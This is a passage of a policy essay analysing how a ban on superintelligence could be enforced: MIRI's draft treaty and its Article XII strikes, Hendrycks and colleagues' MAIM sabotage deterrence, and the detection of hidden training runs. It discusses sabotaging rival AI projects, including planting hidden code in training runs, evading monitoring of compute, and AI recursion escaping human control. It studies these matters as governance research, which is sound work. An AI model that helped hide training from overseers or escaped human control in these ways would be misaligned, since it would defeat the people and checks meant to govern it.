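The draft does not define credible evidence, but it makes an attack much easier to justify by counting any unauthorised development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that repeated DeepSeek's 2025 R1 training run to get a better translation program would fall under Article XII, although nobody thinks R1 could destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues defend low limits by arguing that nobody knows how much training is dangerous. That uncertainty is a good reason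 to be cautious in setting a limit, but a weaker reason to bomb whoever exceeds it.

Several rules restrict the attacker:

- Protective Actions are a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in an emergency.
- The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical, "subject to mission requirements".
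- It may not use the action to overthrow a government, seize resources or pursue wider military aims, and it may not annex territory or occupy it permanently.
- It must publicly explain what it is attacking and why, and state the conditions under which it will stop.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips.

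Judged by coercion theory, the public statement and the ban on wider aims are the best parts of the design because they give the target some assurance. They would rule out demands as broad as those the United States made of Iran in early 2026.

The exception for emergencies could often let members avoid the rule that force must be a last resort. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in little more than a day at full speed, so a member that discovered a forbidden run might claim that it had no time for sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place shortens breakout time. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose the riskier design because it lets people keep using today's AI.

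After an attack, the Executive Council would review whether it had been necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. If not, the council could impose extra monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. But since the council normally acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The review could therefore restrain a smaller member, but it would do little to restrain the two countries most able to carry out such attacks.

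Members would also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. Governments might sign this sincerely while imagining a strike on some other country. A government whose data centre had just been bombed would probably deny that the action was measured, and its public would be unlikely to care about the terms of Article XII.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet worm, the 2025 air strikes and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. These cases show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes. Only the sanctions had clear authority from the Security Council, and none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

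Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues write theirs down to warn would-be violators, and because a written rule can also limit the attacker. A public text makes a threat clearer, but it would make the threat more credible only if the members had good reason to carry it out when the time came.

### Leaving the agreement

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and then tested a nuclear bomb. The draft is meant to prevent a similar exit. A state could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but only with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it would still be subject to Article XII.

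For a small country, leaving would thus mean giving up most of its AI industry. The United States or China would formally face the same obligation, but only the other would be strong enough to enforce it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the treaty text. For example, each country could install a switch that permanently shuts down the other's clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Governments could then punish a withdrawing state without an air strike, but each would have to trust its rival not to use these measures for some other purpose.

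### States that never join

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, expects the benefits of membership to persuade most countries to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes. Richer members would help poorer ones with technology and with monitoring costs, which are a greater burden for small economies.

States that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to chips. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The memory comes mainly from two Korean companies and one American one. If the coalition included these countries and China, an outsider would find it almost impossible to produce the best chips, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

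Members would also refuse to buy AI services from non-members, so that companies could not profit by moving to a country without safety rules. They would forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it could face arrest. Former AI researchers would get paid positions in safer work, so that non-members would find it harder to recruit them. If a state still pursued the banned research, members would impose sanctions, sabotage the work and finally seize or destroy the state's hardware.

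Most of this plan has better support in the nuclear record than Article XII does. Miller found that sanctions work best on governments that depend on the country threatening them and have not yet started a weapons programme. Nearly every country depends on trade with the United States or China, and few have the chips to train a frontier model. Denying a country chips also works even if its government isn't persuaded. But chip denial would take years to weaken a country that already owned a large stock, and the team considers it vital that such countries join.

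Gaps in membership could also undermine the coalition from within. The team acknowledges that if one state raced to build superintelligence and the others were not sure they could stop it, the others might abandon the agreement and race as well. Members therefore have much more reason to stop the first violator than the danger of its project alone would give them.

### Whether international law allows it

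The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on Article 51, claiming that self-defence may require pre-emptive action to stop the development of superintelligence, because superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. The draft on the book's website also makes this claim, but its authors admit that they are not well-versed in international law.

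Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before it is attacked. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such an act could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A strike on a data centre would probably come months or years before anyone could finish a superintelligence. Such a strike would usually be called preventive, though the draft calls it pre-emptive.

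Preventive attacks have far less legal support. When Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised his government that international law allowed pre-emption only as a proportionate response to an imminent attack. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general reached a similar conclusion in 2004. It said states should take the case for preventive force to the Security Council, because allowing one state to decide alone would mean allowing all of them to.

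Some lawyers interpret imminence more broadly, which gives the draft its best defence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments should also consider how large an attack would be and whether they would have another good chance to stop it. If nobody could stop a finished superintelligence, the last chance to stop it would be during training.

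But Bethlehem was writing about terrorists who were planning attacks. A government that trains a large model in the hope of finding new medicines is not planning to attack anyone, even if its project would end in disaster. To justify force against such a project under Article 51, lawyers would have to treat a possible accident as an armed attack. That would stretch the rule a long way, and other governments could use the same reasoning to justify striking a rival's virus laboratory or nuclear power station.

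Signing the agreement would not solve this problem. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it, and where a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. The members therefore could not give themselves a new right to bomb outsiders. They would have a somewhat stronger legal case for bombing one another, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its territory. But a government about to be bombed would presumably withdraw its consent, and lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier in a treaty would still count.

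The Security Council could provide the missing authority. It can authorise force against a threat to peace even if no attack is imminent, and it imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 even though the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft mentions appealing to the Council only as one of several steps that should normally come before force. A coalition led by the United States and China could instead ask the Council, when the agreement takes effect, to declare that unauthorised work on superintelligence threatens peace. Russia, Britain and France could each veto that declaration, so all three would have to at least abstain, and none would be likely to authorise an attack on itself.

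Governments have broken these rules before with little punishment, so a state that feared extinction would be unlikely to hold back because it lacked a resolution. The law would still affect who helped that state. Allies might refuse to let it use their bases for an attack they considered illegal, and the target could more easily present itself as the victim of aggression.

### A nuclear-armed state that refuses

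Critics illustrate the danger by imagining the usual roles reversed. China's leader, convinced that AI threatens humanity, gives the United States six months to close OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatens to bomb American data centres if it doesn't. The US government would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more demands, from China and then from others. It would probably refuse, move its data centres somewhere safer and speed up its research, with less attention to safety. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war.

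A treaty would make the demand more respectable, but a nuclear-armed state that stayed outside would face much the same choice. The critics add that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have safer options, such as cutting off the state's chip supply and internet connections and spending far more on making AI safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they suggest that people who expect defections imagine a gamble that some government might take, with a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They believe that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die.

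This is a good reply if governments agree with them. A convinced government would need inspections to reassure it about others, but no threat to restrain it. The threat matters only for an unconvinced government, which may become more eager to build when others stop because it would then be the only one with advanced AI. If the leading powers accepted the limits themselves, a holdout would find it less humiliating and less dangerous to comply, but more profitable to continue.

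The supplement also answers that an unconvinced leader would not want to risk defying a coalition of great powers that feared for their lives. Those powers would have shown that their fear was real by giving up their own most valuable technology. The ultimatum in the critics' example comes from a single rival that has made no such sacrifice, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the treaty.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that if North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built a hidden data centre, the United States and China should threaten to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the war that followed, but he would accept the risk. To carry out such a threat, the United States would need to fear AI far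 more than it feared North Korean nuclear weapons in 1994, when it held back from a strike even though North Korea had not yet tested a bomb.

How much fear would justify an attack is a matter of several numbers, and people who argue about it often mention only one. In the discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader thought the policy made sense if the chance of AI killing everyone was above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" if the chance was below 20 per cent. Others thought that 10 or 20 per cent was enough. Leaving aside the other costs of a strike, it reduces the expected harm only if

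a·s > n·h

Here a is the chance that the project would end in extinction if nobody stopped it, s is the chance that the strike would prevent this, n is the chance that the strike would lead to nuclear war, and h is the harm of such a war as a share of the harm of extinction. The values below are invented, and n is 0.3 throughout.

| a | s | h | a·s | n·h | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
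| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.15 | Strike |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Hold back |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.015 | Strike |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.15 | Hold back |

Someone who considers extinction 20 times worse than nuclear war can favour a strike even if extinction is fairly unlikely. But in the last row, even near-certainty that AI would cause extinction does not justify a strike that would probably fail. Against a large nuclear power with many data centres, s might well be low, since past attacks on nuclear programmes mostly only delayed them.

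The value of a is also easy to overstate. It refers to one project, and a run slightly above 10^24 operations would be much less dangerous than AI development as a whole. Advocates can answer that an unpunished violation would encourage others and might destroy the agreement, so the choice is between enforcing the ban and losing it. That would raise the value of striking, but only if the agreement survived the strike, which it might not if the strike drew members into a war with a nuclear power.

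North Korea is also an easier target than most nuclear-armed states. It cannot make advanced chips and depends heavily on China, which in this scenario belongs to the coalition. Russia has thousands of warheads, so a threat to bomb its data centres would be much harder to believe. If China refused to join, the coalition MIRI describes would not exist, and an American threat to strike Chinese data centres would closely resemble the ultimatum in the critics' example.

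## Mutual threats of sabotage

Unlike MIRI's agreement, which would work only if the United States and China both signed it, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no signatures. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that great powers will sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, and that each government will hold back because it expects sabotage.

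### Why a state would sabotage its rival's AI

A rival that builds a superintelligence may soon have weapons that nobody can resist if it keeps control of the AI. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone, including states that had no part in building it. A government can therefore want to stop the rival's project without deciding which outcome is more likely.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) regard an "intelligence recursion" as the most plausible route to dominance. Here, AI systems do AI research without human help, and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could grow into an overwhelming one. A recursion could also end with nobody in control, because humans would supervise so little of the work.

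Hendrycks and Khoja, who also works at the Center for AI Safety, argue that states can easily damage such projects. Frontier training needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. A great power could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. Most labs have lax security. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on an influential five-level security scale, where only level five withstands a well-resourced state's best efforts. Better security would slow a company's research and might let competitors overtake it.

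Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* ranks possible attacks by severity. The least severe is hacking, followed by cutting cables, murdering researchers and launching missile strikes. The most severe is setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the United States.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will use sabotage to hold back one another's AI development, and they recommend that governments preserve this standoff and make it more stable. The recommendation could be wrong even if the prediction is right, for instance if the threats were likely to end in nuclear war.

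Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, examine only the prediction. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that governments would recognise the danger in time or dare to act on it. Delaney later divided the prediction into three parts and estimated each, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent).
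- If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

These multiply to about 25 per cent. A commenter on Delaney's review put the three at 90, 95 and 70 per cent, or about 60 per cent overall, but was counting low-level sabotage such as hacking. The commenter gave direct Chinese strikes only about a 20 per cent chance. All these figures are guesses, and the two people may disagree more about how much damage counts than about China.

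For the recommendation, Delaney compares a standoff with an American race to superintelligence that China does not sabotage. Let e be the chance that the standoff ends in nuclear war. Let a₁ be the chance of solving alignment with the extra time a standoff would buy, and a₀ the chance without it. A future that the United States and China share is worth v, and one that the United States dominates is worth u. If a nuclear war leaves nothing of value, which is a simplification, the standoff is better when

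(1 − e)·a₁·v > a₀·u

Suppose extra time would raise the chance of solving alignment from a₀ = 0.3 to a₁ = 0.6, and that v is 0.8 and u is 1. The standoff is better than the race if the chance of nuclear war is below about 38 per cent. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, with a₀ at 0.85 and a₁ at 0.9, would prefer the race even if the standoff carried no risk of war. People who agree completely about how China would behave can therefore still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM.

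### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage without rules would be dangerous, and list measures to make it less so. Governments would tell one another in advance how they would escalate, starting with small attacks, so that a rival could back down before anyone fired a missile. They would keep discussing which kinds of AI work they could not accept. They would also allow some checks on their projects, such as on the location of chips, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

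Another measure is to build data centres away from cities, military bases and essential services, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

The oddest measure is to leave AI projects vulnerable on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defences that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want labs to reach the highest security level. If Chinese spies can see what an American lab is doing, Beijing has less reason to assume the worst, and if they can disable the work by hacking, it has less reason to bomb the lab. But strong intelligence services that can get into a lab can also steal from it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so labs would have to keep out criminals while remaining open to the world's best hackers. That may be possible for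 a while, though AI could soon make ordinary criminals better at hacking.

Governments may not voluntarily leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader who defended MAIM suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage a rival's large underground data centre. Such construction is easier to recognise than a dangerous algorithm, but the threat would also apply to a government that built underground only to protect its ordinary computing.

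### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return, but the two work quite differently.

| Step | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
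| How the other side finds out | Satellites and radar detect the missiles | Spies report it, or inspectors if the rival admits them |
| When it responds | After the attack begins | Before the project is finished |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Delays or destroys the project |
| What the threat depends on | Enough weapons survive the attack | The project remains open to sabotage |

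Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while governments could argue for months about whether a rival's AI has become too dangerous. Two other features on their list are the victim's ability to identify its attacker and its ability to hit back after an attack.

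Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these two points apply the wrong standard, because MAIM does not require anyone to survive an attack and retaliate, and a training run is ruined whether or not its owner learns who sabotaged it. They are right about the damage, but they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and anonymous sabotage does this poorly.

RAND researchers raise a more serious objection to the analogy. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that nuclear peace held because striking first was futile, since the victim could always strike back. MAIM relies on striking first. An earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), predicted that each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoia, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".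 A side that finished its superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack, and declared escalation ladders and inspections could make them less nervous. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the race would be calm without MAIM, but it is less persuasive against Mazarr, who has a different plan for avoiding war.

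They prefer to compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which also aims to stop a weapon before it exists. Iran is a closer match than the Cold War, but not a very encouraging one. The strikes set the programme back but left much of Iran's enriched uranium out of inspectors' sight. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Red lines and timing

A state that plans to act before a threshold is crossed has to know where the threshold is. Hendrycks proposes setting it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped draft MIRI's treaty, tests this proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the threshold: nobody should be able to reach the dangerous capability without crossing it, and rivals should be able to monitor it and explain it clearly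 to one another.

Abecassis thinks automated research fails these tests. Labs hand over research to AI gradually, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. AI also improves in general ways, so a model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developers didn't intend it. Developers often cannot predict how capable a model will be, and they can make it considerably more capable after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

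Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter even if it is unclear exactly what would trigger it. American generals have said that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but probably flies more cautiously as a result.

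These examples show that vague threats can deter acts that a state can easily avoid, such as attacking a power grid. But an AI company that automates a little more of its research each month is doing what its customers and shareholders want, and it cannot tell from a vague threat when to stop.

Timing is just as important. Sabotage can work only if

d + g + m < T

Here T is the time from crossing the line to finishing a superintelligence, d is how long the rival takes to notice, g is how long its government takes to decide, and m is how long the sabotage takes to do enough damage. Suppose T is six months, d is two months, and g and m are one month each. The rival then has two months to spare. If it instead climbs an escalation ladder, which is meant to prevent a war, and pauses three times for a month to let the other side reconsider, it finishes a month too late.

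Abecassis points out that some people expect a recursion to be too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. If it took years, there would be time for both spying and diplomacy. But rivals would also have more time to catch up, and so less reason to attack.

Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of those chips in large data centres. Other states could monitor these more easily, and an attack would still come in time, but people would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. MIRI's treaty draft takes the same approach.

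Drawing the line earlier also makes the threat less believable, because a government will hesitate to bomb a half-built data centre that may never produce anything dangerous. Attacks on nuclear programmes were also hardest to justify when the programmes were at an early stage.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines and expect greater transparency to make them possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand that transparency. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish what it cannot see, and it would need the threat to see it. The problem may be less severe at first. Lab security is so poor that spies could probably learn enough to support a crude threat, which might then win access for inspectors. Spying would become harder as security improved.

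### Whether the threat would stop a project

Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from continuing its AI project. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses the project if it stops and loses much the same thing if it continues and suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue.

In the terms that strategists use, this is deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail. Let G be what a finished superintelligence is worth to the state, I the cost of the project, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. The state goes ahead if

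(1 − s)·G > I

With G = 10 and I = 3, sabotage deters the project if it is at least 70 per cent likely to succeed. If the state expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance and sets G at 100, sabotage must be at least 97 per cent likely to succeed.

Critics doubt that sabotage is nearly so reliable. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and can return to an earlier saved version. A computer worm that destroys chips would encounter different hardware in different companies' data centres, and staff could switch off the power before it spread far. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined government to rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

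Abecassis has also taken part in war games about superintelligence in which the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other in secret. The sabotage slowed both countries but stopped neither. If each side lost a quarter of its working time to sabotage, a two-year project would take two years and eight months, and the gap between them would hardly change. A few games are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with past attacks on nuclear programs, which have mostly caused delay.

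Sabotage might work without destroying the model. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its own AI in weapons or military planning, where most of the feared advantage would come from. In the formula, this tactic lowers G without raising s.

If denial is too weak to deter a project, the saboteur can also threaten punishment, meaning harm beyond the loss of the project. Suppose that G is 100, I is 3 and sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of working. To deter the project, the saboteur would have to add punishment worth about 39, or 13 times the project's cost, whenever the sabotage succeeded. Abecassis expects this to mean attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be far more likely to lead to war.

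A state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Using missiles would be a particular problem for China because, as Delaney notes, it seems to have no long-range missiles that the United States could be sure were not nuclear.

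Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research. If the threats focused on a recursion, the state might choose a less dangerous method. If it rejected talks and inspections while building up its defences, other states would at least know what they were facing.

Defences cost money, but they can also make a project more worthwhile by making sabotage less likely to succeed. In the example with G = 100, if a state doubled the cost of its project to 6 and thereby cut the chance of successful sabotage from 97 to 80 per cent, the project would be well worth continuing. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defences ruled out hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left, and a government might consider firing them at a data centre where it wrongly believed its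 rival was training the most advanced AI system so far.

Risk-averse leaders are easier to deter than the formula assumes. Abecassis accepts that a government might abandon a project, despite its high expected value, because it feared losing a vast investment or starting a war. But he thinks fear of coming second could make the same leaders reckless.

### What Beijing and Moscow might think

MAIM works only if governments expect sabotage, and they will expect it only if they think their rivals are afraid. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the main states "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on MAIM, so the evidence about Beijing's view comes from outside observers.

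Accounts of Chinese thinking describe a government that is not yet very worried. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, found most reports agreed that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and consider using AI throughout the economy as important as having the best model. Delaney finds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that present methods will lead to superintelligence. A government with these views would have little reason to risk war over an American training run, though it might still hack American labs to steal from them.

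That could change quickly. The reader who gave Delaney higher odds expects Beijing to become alarmed once AI systems can hack computers by themselves or help people make biological weapons. Another reader thinks Chinese technology companies will always be able to assure China's leaders that they are only slightly behind.

Russia may be the more likely saboteur. It has thousands of nuclear warheads but little chance of winning an AI race, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' work. Russia has hardly any frontier AI projects, so nobody could restrain it by threatening them, and much of the danger in MAIM is therefore one-sided.

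### The opposite advice

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of MAIM's advice. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and hide, disperse and harden its data centres, so that an attack would not be worth attempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say explicitly that their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI.

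These plans rest on a different forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no country would suddenly gain control over the rest. He argues that leaders will see this and stay calm. If he is right, countries that adopt MAIM would be threatening war to prevent something unlikely to happen. But if a recursion is possible, a government that expected permanent subjection would have little to gain from keeping a promise not to attack.

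Both RAND plans try to make the arrival of superintelligence less likely to start a war, but neither would stop anyone from building it. They would also remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends, so a country cannot apply both the RAND and the MAIM advice to its data centres.

### Whether MAIM could enforce a standing limit

MAIM is better suited to stopping an open bid for dominance. Rivals are most alarmed by the gap between their own AI and the leader's, as a defender of the proposal stressed in reply to Wildeford and Delaney. If the United States and China advanced at the same speed, no gap would open, and neither would have that reason to attack even as both approached superintelligence. Delaney describes the outcome supporters hope for as the two countries slowly increasing their capabilities together, which limits their speed but not how capable their AI can eventually become.

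Fear of losing control of AI could limit its development, because that fear applies however close the race is. But a government that feared its rival's AI for this reason would also have to fear its own. If both governments feared losing control, each would mainly need proof that the other had stopped, and inspections would provide this more safely than sabotage.

A standing limit also has to last, and MAIM does little to prevent progress in algorithms and chips. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that this progress will continue until dangerous training no longer needs a large data centre. One of Delaney's readers calculated that, at current rates of improvement, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. Many more governments and companies could afford that, and they would be much harder for saboteurs to find. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM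 would hold for some years, until states had built a system they could verify.

MAIM could help enforce a limit that states had already agreed on. If Washington and Beijing accepted a cap on training compute, each could threaten any data centre that broke it, and both would know what was forbidden. Article XII of MIRI's draft works this way, and also specifies when the attacker has to stop. Without such an agreement, a state that gave up a project under threat could not be sure whether the saboteur was still building its own. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, so even an effective saboteur would probably have to accept limits on itself.

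## Finding and disabling a forbidden AI project

A treaty organisation and a lone rival both have to discover a forbidden project before it succeeds, and then stop it for long enough to matter. Nuclear enforcers struggled with both tasks. In 1964 American analysts were watching the wrong site in China, and after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq began a secret weapons programme.

### What outsiders can see

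AI chips are the most useful thing to look for, because frontier training takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. With those companies' help, an enforcer could count new chips as they left the factory. Millions of chips are already in use, and Scher and colleagues propose searching for these by combining supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

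Large data centres are hard to hide, as the IT professor Mike Chapple points out in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity use indicates roughly how large a centre is. An H100 chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A thousand need about 1.5 megawatts, which a factory could use without attracting attention, and sixteen need about 24 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply.

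An enforcer can learn from such clues how much computing power a state has and roughly where it is, but usually needs somebody inside to learn what the state is doing with it. Taiwan's last secret work on plutonium ended in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States. AI researchers change employers often, which should make informants easier to find than in a weapons laboratory, at least until a government takes over the project and restricts the researchers' travel.

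### What stays hidden

The chips that train a new model can also run an existing one for customers, and the building looks the same from above in both cases. Under MIRI's draft agreement, monitors would therefore begin by working out whether a cluster is training a model or running one. They could do that in a data centre that admitted them, but an enforcer dealing with a state outside the agreement would have to guess.

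Nuclear work is easier to detect than AI development. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and a test explosion shakes the ground and may scatter fallout. A training run gives off heat, but nothing outside the building changes when the model becomes dangerous. A better algorithm leaves even less evidence because it is only an idea and a few pages of code.

AI Frontiers uses DeepSeek's R1 model to show how badly outsiders can misjudge progress. DeepSeek built R1 with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used, partly because of better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The article concludes that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, and that governments should also track new algorithms, new model designs, methods of learning from less data, the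 movement of talent and the supply of energy.

That is sound advice for a government trying to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence, but it matters less for one enforcing a limit on compute. R1's training run would have broken the limit in MIRI's draft, so an enforcer monitoring DeepSeek's chips could have caught the violation without understanding the algorithms. A limit based on chips is cruder than one based on dangerous abilities, but outsiders have a much better chance of checking it.

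Spies would have better access to American AI laboratories than to Chinese ones. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and considers Chinese ones much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that can watch its citizens with few restrictions. Foreigners can examine the many models that Chinese companies publish, but a company that broke a limit would presumably not publish the model that broke it. Its government might also spread false reports that understate the country's progress in AI.

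### Misses and false alarms

An enforcer can act on a false alarm or miss a real threat. In AI Frontiers' examples, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was surging ahead in AI. American spies might also miss a powerful new model design, leaving the United States to do nothing while China won the race.

Both mistakes weaken a threat. Let h be the chance that the enforcer attacks a state that is cheating, and f the chance that it attacks a state that is complying. As before, W is what complying is worth to the target, V is what continuing is worth, and C is what the target loses in an attack. Leaving aside further demands, the target complies only if

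W − fC ≥ V − hC

which is the same as

(h − f)·C ≥ V − W

So the threat depends on the gap between h and f. With W = 6, V = 10 and C = 12, that gap has to be at least a third. The values of h and f below are invented.

| Enforcer | Chance of attacking a cheat (h) | Chance of attacking a complying state (f) | Gap | Does the target comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
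| Poorly informed and cautious | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| Poorly informed and nervous | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

The nervous enforcer catches more cheats than the well-informed one but deters fewer, because a state that obeys it still has an even chance of being bombed. A government that responds to poor intelligence by striking on weaker evidence may therefore make its own threat useless. Inspections are valuable because they can both raise the chance of catching a cheat and lower the chance of bombing a state that obeys.

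### How long a breakout would take

The time a training run takes is

t = R/(N·u)

where R is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips and u is how many useful operations each chip performs per second. An H100 can manage about 10^15 a second at full speed, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 is a more realistic value for u. At that rate, the 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, compared with two years at full speed.

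If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run needs only 1/27 of the operations to produce an equally capable model.

| H100 chips | 10^24 operations today | An equally capable model after three years of threefold gains | 10^26 operations today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | 67 days | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours | 8 years |
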